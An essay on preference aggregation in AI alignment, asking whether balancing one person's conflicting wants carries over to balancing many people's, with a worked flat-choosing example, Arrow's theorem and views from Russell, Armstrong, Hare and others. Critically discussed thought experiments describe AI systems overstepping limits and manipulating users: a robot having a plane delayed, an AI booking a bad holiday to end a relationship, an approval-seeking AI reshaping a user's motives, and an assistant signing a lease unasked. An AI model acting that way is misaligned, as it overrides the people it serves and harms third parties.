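# From balancing one person's wants to balancing many people's: does the method carry over?

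## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Most of its work relies on preferences: researchers gather evidence of what people choose, or say they would choose, and build systems that try to deliver it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes this approach, identifies two tasks in it. A system with one user should satisfy that user's preferences as far as it can, while a system with many users should satisfy their preferences as combined by some procedure. The problem of combining preferences is older than AI. Economists and philosophers study it in social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one collective decision.

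It is tempting to see serving many people as a bigger helping of serving one. Ana, who is looking for a flat, wants low rent, quiet and a short commute, and no flat on the market is best on all three. A machine that helps her already has a conflict to settle. Three flatmates who disagree about where to live seem to have the same conflict, spread over more heads. Set out as an argument:

1. One person has wants that conflict.
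2. A machine that serves one person well must balance those wants, and a capable machine can do so.
3. The preferences of a group conflict in the same way, only there are more of them.
4. So a machine that can balance one person's wants can, in principle, balance a group's preferences.

The main difficulty is that "in the same way" can mean at least three things. The claim about ability is that a machine can compute a compromise among people just as it can among one person's wants. The claim about form is that the same mathematics describes both problems. The claim about justification, which is much stronger, is that whatever makes a trade-off right for one person also makes it right between people. Someone can accept the first two claims and still deny that the people who lose by the compromise have been given a good reason to accept it.

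### Three flats, read two ways

An example with three flats helps distinguish these claims. Each flat has a score from 0 to 10 for cost, quiet and commute. Higher scores are better, so a 10 for cost means a cheap flat.

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: cost | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Row 2: quiet | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Row 3: commute | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Simple sum | 14 | 18 | 17 |

On a first reading, the rows are Ana's three wants. A *want* is one consideration that a person cares about, and it can conflict with that person's other wants. Ana would rank B first if she considered only quiet, and last if she considered only the commute. A *preference* is her ranking of one flat above another after taking all her relevant wants into account. If a point matters equally to her in every row, she can add up each column, and she prefers B to C and C to A.

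Now suppose the same rows represent three flatmates who have to rent together. Jo cares only about cost, Kim only about quiet and Lee only about the commute. Each row now holds everything that matters to one person, so Jo prefers A to B and B to C. The numbers 10, 7 and 2 are a *utility function* for Jo, meaning numbers that represent a person's preferences by giving higher values to the options the person ranks higher. The numbers 25, 19 and 9 would do just as well. They are Jo's scores doubled, with 5 added, so they keep the order of the flats and the relative size of the gaps between them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. A family of theorems justifies using such numbers, the best known of them by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the theorems show that a utility function can represent any preferences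 that obey certain axioms of rationality.

A *weight* is the number by which we multiply a want's scores, or a person's, before adding them up. The simple sum gives every row a weight of 1. With a weight of 2 on the commute, the totals become 18 for A, 19 for B and 26 for C. Even a weight of 1.2 puts C ahead. B's win therefore depends on a choice of weights, which is easy to overlook because multiplying by 1 doesn't change the scores.

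Adding is only one *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several rankings or sets of scores into one ranking or choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. One rule awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, one eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and one uses head-to-head majorities.

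Some comparisons need no weights. Under the *Pareto condition*, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should put it higher. Suppose a fourth flat scored 6, 9 and 0. It is worse than B on every row, so Jo, Kim and Lee would all prefer B, and the fourth flat satisfies none of Ana's wants better than B does. The condition doesn't help to rank A, B and C, since each beats each of the others on at least one row. It settles the cases in which nobody has to give anything up, which are the cases where a machine's help is least needed.

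Under simple addition, B scores highest for both Ana and the flatmates, with 18 points each time. Comparing B with the runner-up, C, helps test whether it is an equally good answer for both. Moving from C to B improves cost by 5 points and quiet by 4, but worsens the commute by 8. For Ana this is a *one-person trade-off*, because she takes the longer journey and also gets the cheaper, quieter flat. For the flatmates it is a *between-person trade-off*, because Lee bears the whole loss of 8 while the gains of 5 and 4 go to Jo and Kim. The net figure is +1 in both cases, so it doesn't show who gained and who lost.

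### Ability and form

The claim about ability is the easiest to accept. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a social choice problem whenever an AI's decisions affect more than one person, and shows that the problem can be quite tractable. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, aligning the system becomes a linear optimisation problem, for which standard methods exist. A planner can maximise total utility subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group, then work back from the solution to a procedure for aligning the system. The paper illustrates this with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Not all utilities will fit the linear form, but balancing the wants of three flatmates is clearly not very difficult.

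A computation of this kind starts once somebody has said what to maximise and within what limits. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) isolates this point in a setting where two users have each rated a list of options and a language model must recommend one option to both. The users can express their preferences in full without settling how to combine them. Deciding who may choose the rule for combining them is a separate task from applying it. Ana is the obvious person to set the weights on her own wants, but nobody is the obvious person to set them for Jo, Kim and Lee as a group. In practice, developers often leave this question unstated. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), collapsing conflicting judgements into a single collective preference fixes trade-offs among competing values and hides how they were fixed.

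The two problems are also alike in form, and some writers use the likeness in the opposite direction, to explain the individual through the group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes one person's decision as a "social" choice among the many influences on that person. It also applies the field's most famous result to the individual. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. One condition is that the ranking of two options should not depend on how people rank a third. The paper suggests that the result is much less shocking inside a single person, because psychologists already know that an irrelevant extra option can reverse someone's choice between two others. This seems right, and it is a reason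 for caution about the analogy. The theorem is the same in both settings, but most people would mind much more if an irrelevant option changed the result of an election than if it changed one person's choice.

The similarity between a person and a group can also count against the argument. In *The self-unalignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) model the human side of alignment as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. They hold that humans are at odds with themselves both individually and collectively, and complain that researchers tend to assume an aligned AI will somehow know how to deal with the inner conflict. In one of their examples, a user asks for help choosing a holiday with a partner. The AI works out what the user's various motives would agree on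 after years of reflection, concludes that the user really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to cause the breakup. If a group is like a person, and balancing one person's wants can go this badly, then balancing a group's wants will run into the same difficulty on a larger scale.

It is not always clear what counts as a one-person case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies how to fit a decision rule to a single individual whose priorities clash. In a trolley dilemma, the individual may want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to save close family. If a thousand strangers are on one side and the individual's mother is on the other, this person may be unable to give any answer with moral authority. Although the conflict is within one person, other people would die, so this is not a one-person trade-off like Ana's over her commute.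 A machine that learned to settle such dilemmas for one user would already be trading some people's interests against others', according to that user's priorities.

### Russell's position

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to the argument but stops short of it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that machines learn to predict people's preferences without adopting them. For example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there but can still cook it for the meat-eaters next door. He writes that a machine could in principle learn eight billion preference models, one for each person on Earth. He regards the variety of human preferences as probably the easiest of the difficulties that people pose for AI.

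Russell thinks AI researchers would be naive to expect to find the right way to handle trade-offs between people without learning what the social sciences already know. He starts with the simplest proposal, a machine that attends only to its owner, and shows what is wrong with it. In his example, Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and has a meeting with a secretary-general half an hour after the dinner begins. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by having the secretary-general's plane delayed. This is hard to fault as a way of balancing Harriet's wants, but it works by making things worse for somebody else.

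Russell's "one plausible answer" for machines that serve many people is to give everyone's preferences equal weight and maximise the sum of their utilities. In support, he cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum from fairly weak assumptions. He notes that adding people's utilities requires putting them on the same scale, and that whether this is possible has been debated for 150 years or more. He suspects that such comparisons are meaningful.

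Russell defended the same view in *Human-Compatible AI*, an exchange with Gardels published in the magazine *Noema*. Gardels had argued that the diversity of human values defeats any attempt to align AI with a single conception of the good. Russell replied that no one he knows of in the field believes in installing a single set of values, and that plural values are "far from impossible to handle". For example, an AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect Chinese people's values when its action affected only them, and likewise for Americans. When an action affects both groups and their preferences conflict, the AI will have to make trade-offs, but Russell argues that any other decision-maker, from the UN to God, would face them too.

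So Russell holds that machines can represent many people's preferences, and that a sum is one reasonable way to combine them. He does not hold that a trade-off between people is right because it would be right within one person. In the same exchange he limits the weight a religious belief can have when it requires killing someone, because the victim's right to life comes first. He also co-wrote the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which urges developers to draw on social choice theory when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

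### An argument for the strong claim

The British philosopher Richard Hare defended the claim about justification, though he was writing about moral reasoning, not machines. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that conflicts between people "reduce themselves" to conflicts within one person, who should settle them like any other inner conflict. Rabinowicz's *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009) reconstructs the argument with an example. A teacher would like to cycle to a meeting with two students, John and Mary, who are already waiting and would rather the teacher drove. The teacher's preference for cycling has strength 4, and John's and Mary's preferences against it have strengths 3 and 2, on a common scale that Hare more or less takes for granted.

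Hare holds that a moral judgement must apply equally to any situation in which the same people have swapped places. The teacher must therefore imagine being John, with John's desires, and being Mary, with hers. Hare also holds that anyone who fully knows what they would want in another person's position acquires an equally strong wish about what should happen to them in that position. The teacher then has three preferences to balance, one for cycling and two against. The sum is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the teacher should drive. A utilitarian who added up the preferences of three separate people would reach the same conclusion, as Hare intended. John Rawls would see this as a fault, because he objected that utilitarianism extends one person's principle of choice to a whole society.

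Rabinowicz focuses on a gap that earlier critics had noticed, and calls it the No-Conflict Problem. Ana's wants conflict with each other because they all bear on the same choice. The teacher's three preferences are about three different situations, two of them imaginary, so they do not yet conflict and there is nothing to balance. For example, cycling today satisfies the preference about the real situation without frustrating the preference about what should happen if the teacher were John.

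Hare can reply that a moral judgement must be uniform across all three situations, so one of the preferences has to be extended to the other situations and prevail there. With a single student this gives the utilitarian answer, as 4 outweighs 3. With two students it does not, because the wish to cycle is compared with John's objection in one imagined situation and Mary's in another. It outweighs each objection separately and is never compared with the two combined. The same problem arises with the flats. In a move from C to B, Lee would lose 8, Jo would gain 5 and Kim would gain 4. Lee's loss is larger than either gain, so comparing one person at a time keeps the flatmates in C, whereas addition would send them to B.

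One critic proposed that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely, which brings the sum back. Rabinowicz objects that people who only pretend to accept a premise will not actually accept the conclusion. Lee, who knows which flatmate has the long commute, might raise the same objection.

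## Balancing one person's competing wants

The argument from one person to many relies on the assumption that a capable machine can balance Ana's wants. The standard method is simple enough to work through on paper. The machine lists her wants, scores each option on each want, and asks how much of one want she would give up for a gain on another. It then turns her answers into weights and adds up each option's weighted scores.

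The flat table covers the first two steps. For the third, the machine might ask Ana how many points of quiet she would give up for one more point on the commute. Suppose she says two, and adds that she would swap a point of quiet for a point of cost. Her weights are then 1 for cost, 1 for quiet and 2 for the commute. As before, doubling the commute makes C the winner. Other answers could have led to any of the three flats:

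| Weights for cost, quiet and commute | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 18 | 17 | B |
| 1, 1, 2 | 18 | 19 | 26 | C |
| 3, 1, 1 | 34 | 32 | 21 | A |

Ana has the authority to count the commute double without showing that it is objectively twice as important as quiet, because she will make the journey every morning and live with the mistake if she has misjudged how much she minds it. An assistant could reasonably remind her that she complained about noise all last year, but it shouldn't change the commute's weight from 2 to 1 without asking her.

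The method assumes, however, that she trades at the same rate everywhere, when she might give up two points of quiet in a silent flat but not in one where she can barely sleep. Her answers must also agree with each other, because any two of her exchange rates fix the third. If a commute point is worth two quiet points, and a quiet point is worth one cost point, then a commute point must be worth two cost points. If she says it is worth only one, no set of weights fits all her answers, and the machine has to drop one of them. Depending on which one it drops, B wins, C wins, or A ties with C.

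### Armstrong's procedure

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more ambitious version of the method. It aims to construct a single utility function for one person at one time, though he expects people's answers to be patchy and contradictory. The function is built from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it.

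The machine collects these comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions. They have to be short because a long scenario could create a preference the person didn't have before. The machine then uses machine learning to group similar comparisons and extend them to situations the person has never considered. Finally, it puts the results on a common scale and adds them up.

Armstrong isn't very worried about contradictions, because he thinks a person's preferences are very rarely in total opposition and a weighted sum will produce a compromise. For example, an altruist with a violent streak could do charity work and play aggressive video games. This is plausible when someone can divide their time between several activities. It helps less with flats, because Ana has to choose one.

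The procedure also covers preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences. Ana might be careful with money and wish she cared less about it. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it concerns. If Ana's wish halved the weight on cost and left the other two weights at 1, A would score 9, B 14.5 and C 16. She would end up in C, which has a short commute, even though she minds commuting no more than before.

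*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else, so the procedure gives both groups of situations the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt receive a positive score, though common sense suggests that none should. The post concedes that these values look odd. In this example, a meta-preference that only the bins should matter removes them. Without it, the procedure would have assigned the robot a preference it didn't have, and it could do the same to Ana.

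The robot example also shows that one agent's preferences shouldn't always be combined by adding them. When a second robot joins, the first wants to do at least as much of the useful sorting as the second. A sum of the two robots' achievements can't express this preference, so the post uses something close to the minimum of the two.

Armstrong acknowledges that the designer constructs the resulting utility function and could do so in many ways. The designer has to choose a default way of combining preferences before any meta-preference can modify it. So even a utility function for Ana alone would partly reflect the designer's judgement. Meta-preferences must also be ordered so that each one refers only to those below it. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to reject whatever a machine says one really wants, remain an unsolved problem. Armstrong's project does not cover how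 to combine different people's utility functions.

### When Ana can only rank

Many people would struggle to name exchange rates between their wants. Ana may only be able to rank the flats on each want. She ranks them A, B, C by cost, B, C, A by quiet, and C, A, B by commute. A natural rule is to prefer whichever of two flats ranks higher on more wants. A then beats B on cost and commute, B beats C on cost and quiet, and C beats A on quiet and commute. Whichever flat she chooses, another one beats it on two of the three wants.

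If a machine showed her two flats at a time and kept the one she preferred, the order would decide the result. Starting with A and B would end with C, starting with B and C would end with A, and starting with C and A would end with B.

Other rules for combining rankings avoid the cycle, but Arrow's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) covers in detail, shows that they all have some fault of their own. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two rankings to combine. Arrow asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

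- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always returns a complete ranking of the options, with no cycles.
- It obeys the Pareto condition.
- It ranks any two options using only the way the original rankings order those two.
- It has no dictator, meaning no single ranking whose preferences always prevail.

No rule for combining rankings meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. The theorem also applies to a rule that combines Ana's rankings by cost, quiet and commute into one overall preference.

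There is some experimental evidence that people's preferences can be circular. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew on this evidence and offered a theory that predicts circular preferences when people judge by numerous criteria. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe individuals' preferences even approximately. This is because no three numbers assigned to the flats can make A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

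Circular choices don't prove that a person's preferences are circular. People who are almost indifferent may answer differently from one minute to the next, and some psychologists have argued that the reported cycles don't rule out this kind of wavering. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tried to allow for it. They built lotteries around a mathematical curiosity. For example, suppose one lottery has equally likely prizes of 2, 4 and 9, a second has 1, 6 and 8, and a third has 3, 5 and 7. The first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second pays more than the third in five, and the third pays more than the first in five. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more from each pair will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that people's preferences can be predictably circular, even after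 considering explanations based on noisy but consistent preferences. Because the choices were specially designed, the study is better evidence that such preferences exist than of how common they are.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenged the assumption behind the first half of the argument from one person to many. He observed that philosophers and economists commonly think the theory of individual choice is in much better shape than the theory of collective choice. They assume that people's choices accurately reflect their values, and they know that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Together these seem to provide a respectable way to measure what anyone wants. But one of the axioms rules out cycles, so the method doesn't work for people with circular preferences. If Ana's preferences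 are circular, a machine can't discover her utility function by observing her for longer, because she doesn't have one.

### Do Arrow's conditions matter inside one person?

Arrow chose his conditions with citizens in mind, and some are much less compelling when applied to one person's wants. The clearest example is the ban on dictators. If Jo's ranking of the flats always prevailed, Kim and Lee could object that their interests counted for nothing. Ana may be narrow-minded if she always ranks flats by commute, but she wrongs nobody. She could avoid Arrow's result by letting one want always determine her ranking.

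The demand that a rule should work for any combination of rankings is also less natural here. Citizens can hold whatever views they like, so a voting system has to handle any combination of them. But the ranking of the flats by cost depends on their rents. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's conditions conflict with this dependence of evaluations on facts. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, gives a reason for keeping the demand, at least to begin with. The same procedure is meant to serve different people, whose wants will generate different sets of rankings.

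Other conditions remain more convincing. If one flat is better than another on everything Ana cares about, she should prefer it, as long as her list of wants is complete. The requirement to compare two flats without regard to a third also has some appeal. If flat A went off the market and this made Ana switch from B to C, she might well wonder whether she had compared B and C properly, though people may forgive themselves for being swayed by an irrelevant option.

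The most important difference is that Arrow's framework uses only rankings. There is a reason for this restriction when choosing for groups, since people have no obvious shared unit for measuring their gains. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social choices. Ana can often supply the missing information herself. Once she says that the commute counts double, the cycle disappears and C wins.

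Binder examines what happens when a person can't do this. In Binder's model, people have several identities, such as parent and professional, each of which ranks only some of the options, and there is no common measure for comparing them. Suppose that when only one identity ranks a pair of options, its ranking becomes the person's overall preference. This seemingly modest condition can lead to a cycle when there are four options. As a parent, someone might prefer job 1 to job 2 and job 3 to job 4. As a scientist, the same person might prefer job 2 to job 3 and job 4 to job 1. If neither identity ranks the pairs that the other does, the person overall prefers job 1 to job 2, job 2 to job 3, job 3 to job 4, and job 4 to job 1.

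Binder also finds a condition that prevents this. Whenever one identity prefers a first option to a second, and another prefers the second to a third, some identity must prefer the first to the third. A person can then rank one option above another without creating a cycle if at least one identity favours it and none opposes it. The flat table meets the condition because each flat beats each of the others on some row. But this also means that in any pair of flats, each is favoured by some identity, so the rule ranks neither above the other and doesn't help Ana choose.

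### Choosing without settling the conflict

Perhaps Ana doesn't need a complete ranking. In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Isaac Levi (1982) argued that both people and groups can act rationally while their values still conflict. He thought most theorists require rational agents to have resolved their conflicts by the time they act, so that they can regard the chosen option as the best, all things considered, and he rejected this requirement. One of his examples is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. The student has to do one or the other, but Levi held that he could, and perhaps should, do so without thinking he had discovered which was better.

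Levi also uses an example from the economist Maurice Allais that involves only money. An urn contains 1 red ball, 89 white balls and 10 blue balls, and a player draws one. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on red, $1 million on white and $5 million on blue. The second choice is between a bet that pays $1 million on red or blue and a bet that pays $5 million on blue only. Allais reported that prudent people most often take the certain million in the first choice and the $5 million bet in the second.

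This pattern looks irrational, because the two choices differ only in what happens on white, and within each choice both options pay the same on white. Under expected utility, both choices depend on the same comparison, and the certain million is better only if the first million adds more than ten times as much value as the next four. Levi suggested that the player may not have a settled view on whether the first million adds that much. The player then compares the worst payoffs, which favours the certain million in the first choice. In the second, the worst payoff is zero either way, so the player compares the next-worst payoffs and picks $5 million over $1 million. On this account the player never judged either option to be better overall, and so hasn't been inconsistent.

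Levi applied the same idea to Arrow's theorem, and credited May with essentially the same argument. If a society may not adopt one citizen's ranking or compare one citizen's gains with another's, it has no way to settle their conflict. The contradiction appears when Arrow requires a settlement anyway. Levi still found the result troubling, because tolerating some unresolved conflicts is very different from adopting conditions that prevent a society from resolving any. He also believed comparisons between people are sometimes legitimate.

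Levi supports the claim about form, since he wanted one theory of rational choice for persons, groups and machines, but he doesn't support the claim about justification. He wrote that treating an institution as an agent doesn't mean owing it the moral concern we owe a person, and that the two differ in morally relevant ways.

### Choices with no correct weights

A machine that followed Levi's advice would have to recognise unresolved conflicts. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't do this. The argument relies on *incommensurable* options, where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good.

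When someone can't choose between two options, there is a way to tell whether the options are equally good. Suppose Ana can't choose between flats B and C, and the landlord of B then lowers the rent slightly. If the two flats had been equally good, B would now be better. If Ana is just as torn as before, they weren't equally good. Philosophers call this the small improvement test.

A weighted sum can't reproduce Ana's reaction because, whatever the weights, either one flat has the higher total or the totals are equal. With a weight of 1.125 on the commute, B and C tie at 18.125, and any improvement to B, however small, puts it ahead.

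The other common technique is to drop an option only if another is at least as good on every want and better on at least one. This filter keeps A, B and C. It would also keep both a flat that scored 10, 10 and 8 and one that scored 0, 0 and 9, though Ana would choose between them immediately. The filter removes some bad options, but it doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones, or incommensurable options from tied ones.

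Wang's examples show why this might matter in practice. The software that plans a driverless car's path typically adds weighted terms for goals such as safety, comfort and progress, and engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk, yet the car continually makes these trade-offs, including ones that a thoughtful person would find hard. Systems that learn from human choices have a related problem, because Ana's choice of C is the same whether she preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about it until she came to prefer it.

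A minority of philosophers deny that options can be incommensurable. They hold that in hard choices one option is better, or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. On that view, the machine's task is to represent Ana's uncertainty about her own weights, and there are established methods for doing this.

Chatbots raise a different doubt because they can readily tell a user that a choice is hard. Wang replies that the language model is predicting text, not weighing the user's options. To label hard choices reliably, the model would also need training data that separate incommensurable options from tied or uncertain ones, and most people can't easily make that distinction. The point about prediction seems weaker when the machine is only an adviser. If Ana just wants to know whether many people would find her choice hard, an accurate prediction may be enough.

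Wang also sketches a possible solution, which suggests that the problem lies in a common design rather than in machines as such. An agent could hold several sets of weights and prefer one option to another only when it scores higher under every set. Suppose Ana considers any weight from 1 to 1.25 on the commute reasonable. At 1, B beats C by 18 to 17. At 1.25, C beats B by 19.25 to 18.25. Because the rankings differ, the machine reports a hard choice. If B improves by half a point, C still wins at 1.25, so the choice remains hard, as the small improvement test requires. A comes last at both weights, however, so the machine can confidently advise Ana to rule it out. Wang has not tested whether such a system would be practical.

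The idea draws on work by Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a torn individual to someone with a group of conflicting jurors in their head. This reverses the argument from one person to many, because it explains a person's hard choice by treating the person as a small group. It also leaves open which weights are permissible. Ana can decide that for herself, but three flatmates would have to agree on whose weights to admit.

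Detecting a hard choice doesn't settle it. Wang thinks people can sometimes settle one by deliberating until their priorities change, and that Sartre's student would partly remake himself in the process. According to Wang, existing AI agents can't revise their own objectives this way, and it isn't clear that anyone should want them to. An agent can still hand the choice back to a human or pick at random. Either would be fine for Ana's flat, because she can decide what sort of life she wants, and nobody else has grounds to complain if she prefers to toss a coin between B and C.

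### The request and the motives behind it

All of these methods treat Ana's answers as reports of what she wants. In Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar's model, an answer is only the output of the process that combines her conflicting parts. "What Ana wants" could then mean that output, what the parts want, or what a better process would have produced from the same parts.

Serving the output means doing what Ana asks. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar imagine a user who wants help to be more productive at work. This user also cares about friends, family, sport and art, and would probably get more done after losing interest in them. An AI that aimed only to fulfil the request might cause that loss of interest, even if it could predict that the user wouldn't really want it. A system that aims at approval might also change the user's inner process, once it has learned how that process works, if this is the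 easiest way to get approval.

The alternative is to serve the parts instead of the request, as the AI does when it books a horrible holiday to end a relationship. It may have identified the user's motives correctly, but it has overridden the user's own way of deciding between them. The flats pose the same dilemma. Suppose Ana has just paid a large bill and asks for the cheapest flat available. An assistant that serves the output will choose A, which scores 0 for quiet. One that serves the parts might sign the lease on C, and Ana could fairly object that she hadn't given it permission.

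Ana may have meta-preferences about how to settle her own conflicts. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar think that relying on these only moves the problem up a level. There may be many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, perhaps infinitely many. Armstrong's ordering of meta-preferences, together with a default method, would select one combination, but this doesn't show that it is the right one for Ana.

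Another proposal is to give the parts more time and computing power and let them bargain. But some values are easier to work out than others, and this alone might give the parts that hold them an advantage. A theorem by Andrew Critch raises a similar problem. It concerns a machine that serves several players with different beliefs and makes one better off whenever it can do so without making another worse off. Over time, the machine must give priority to whichever player's beliefs best predict what it observes. Inside a person, a part with a poor understanding of the world would gradually lose influence, however worthwhile its goals. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar find this "somewhat cruel". They regard social choice theory as relevant but incomplete, because it usually assumes a shared picture of the world and does little to address limited reasoning or changing preferences.

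These are thought experiments, and in the worst of them the AI acts without asking. A sensible assistant would tell Ana that flat A is the cheapest but very noisy, and let her decide. That wouldn't fully remove the dilemma, because what the assistant mentions will affect her decision. But it would remove most of the danger, because the same person reviews the result, can reject it, and lives with whatever she accepts.

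The premise that a capable machine can balance one person's wants is true when her exchange rates between them are reasonably steady, and much less secure when they aren't. Even if a person does resemble a group, the resemblance may not support the argument, because it may show only that both are hard to serve. In hard cases, Ana can change her mind, let one want dominate or toss a coin, and she needs neither a theory nor anyone's consent. If Jo did any of these things on behalf of all three flatmates, Kim and Lee could object.

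## Gathering preferences from several people

A machine that helps Ana needs three rows of numbers, one for each of her wants, and it gets them all from her. If the rows are for Jo, Kim and Lee, it has to ask three people. This can go wrong in ways that have no clear equivalent in Ana's case. Jo can have strong feelings about how Kim lives, or wish Kim harm, whereas Ana's want for quiet is not about her commute. Jo can also lie when the machine asks for preferences.

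### Preferences about other people

So far each flatmate has cared about only one thing. Suppose Kim grows fond of Lee, so that each point Lee gains is worth a quarter of a point to Kim. Kim's comfort scores for the three flats are still 0, 10 and 6, but adding a quarter of Lee's journey scores raises Kim's scores to 1, 10.25 and 8.25. The totals are now 15 for A, 18.25 for B and 19.25 for C, so C wins instead of B.

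Nobody's ranking has changed, and Kim still prefers B. The winner has changed because Lee's commute now counts one and a quarter times, once through Lee's own scores and a quarter through Kim's. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of double counting. BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short online summary, explains the distinction he used between a personal preference, which is about what I do or get, and an *external preference*, which is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that giving people equal consideration means respecting only their personal preferences; otherwise, people with many friends count for more than people with few.

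Some economists would avoid the problem by adding up people's welfare instead of their preferences. Kim's numbers in the sum would then be 0, 10 and 6, regardless of how Kim felt about Lee. The closest parallel in Ana's case is a meta-preference, such as her wish to care less about money, which also changes how much a row counts. But the wish and the row are both hers, so nobody else gains or loses influence.

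External preferences can also be hostile. If Jo resents Kim so much that each point Kim gains takes a point from Jo, Jo's scores become 10, −3 and −4. The totals are then 14 for A, 8 for B and 11 for C. Jo's resentment has cancelled Kim's row, so A wins and Kim has to live in a flat that scores 0 for quiet.

Critics of utilitarianism have often used cases like this, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses several. In one, from Bernard Williams, a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and adding up utilities might favour removing the minority. In another, from Sen, a poorer person could gain at a richer person's expense in two ways. The government could redistribute some of the richer person's money, or it could let the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If each person ends up with the same utility either way,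 someone who judges only by utilities must regard the two outcomes as equally good.

Hare thought conflicts between people reduce to conflicts within one person. He conceded that a Nazi's desire ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. He also thought that ordinary moral principles are made for ordinary situations, so their failure to fit fantastic ones proves little. Chang replies that nobody's desires have to be fantastically intense, because enough people's weaker desires can together outweigh the victims' suffering. If each bigot gains 1 point and each victim loses 1,000, the sum favours the bigots once they outnumber their victims by more than 1,000 to one. Such ratios could easily arise for a machine that served billions of people.

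### What to leave out

Harsanyi, whose theorem Russell cites in support of adding up utilities, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards everyone can't require helping one person hurt another. He later seems to have favoured excluding altruistic preferences as well.

Armstrong has considered the same problem as the next stage after constructing a utility function for each person. He objects to the obvious method, which is to weight each function by the intensity of the person's preferences and add them up, because many preferences concern other people's behaviour or experiences. Some people want to spread their religion or culture, and others want strangers to be free from oppression. A simple sum could therefore give a majority too much power over how everyone else lives.

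Armstrong considers two alternatives. One is to remove all preferences about other people, but this would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems. The other is to remove only preferences for other people's suffering. Wanting a thief punished would still count if the aim were to deter theft or give the victim satisfaction, but not if it were abstract justice. He admits the line may be hard to draw, because wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting other people to have lower status.

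Excluding all external preferences also disadvantages anyone who isn't represented. Ignoring Kim's concern for Lee isn't obviously unfair to Lee, who already has a row. But animals have no rows, and a vegan's concern for them is an external preference. A machine that ignored all such preferences would therefore ignore the animals too, unless its designers gave them rows of their own.

Another of Dworkin's arguments for exclusion is that a utilitarian who counts people equally can't consistently give effect to a Nazi's preference that some people should count for less. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference prevailed, it would be because acting on it satisfied more preferences overall, not because the Nazi's theory of justice was true. The article also notes that Dworkin's argument would give people a great many rights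 against one another's pursuit of their own ends, perhaps enough to trivialise the idea of a right.

An example of Sen's raises a further objection to ignoring external preferences. Two people, one prudish and one not, could read the only copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the other person enjoy it. The other person would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if the prude had to. So both prefer the prude reading it to the other person reading it. But if we count only what each wants to read personally, the book goes to the other person. Both like this outcome less than an available alternative, so it violates the Pareto condition.

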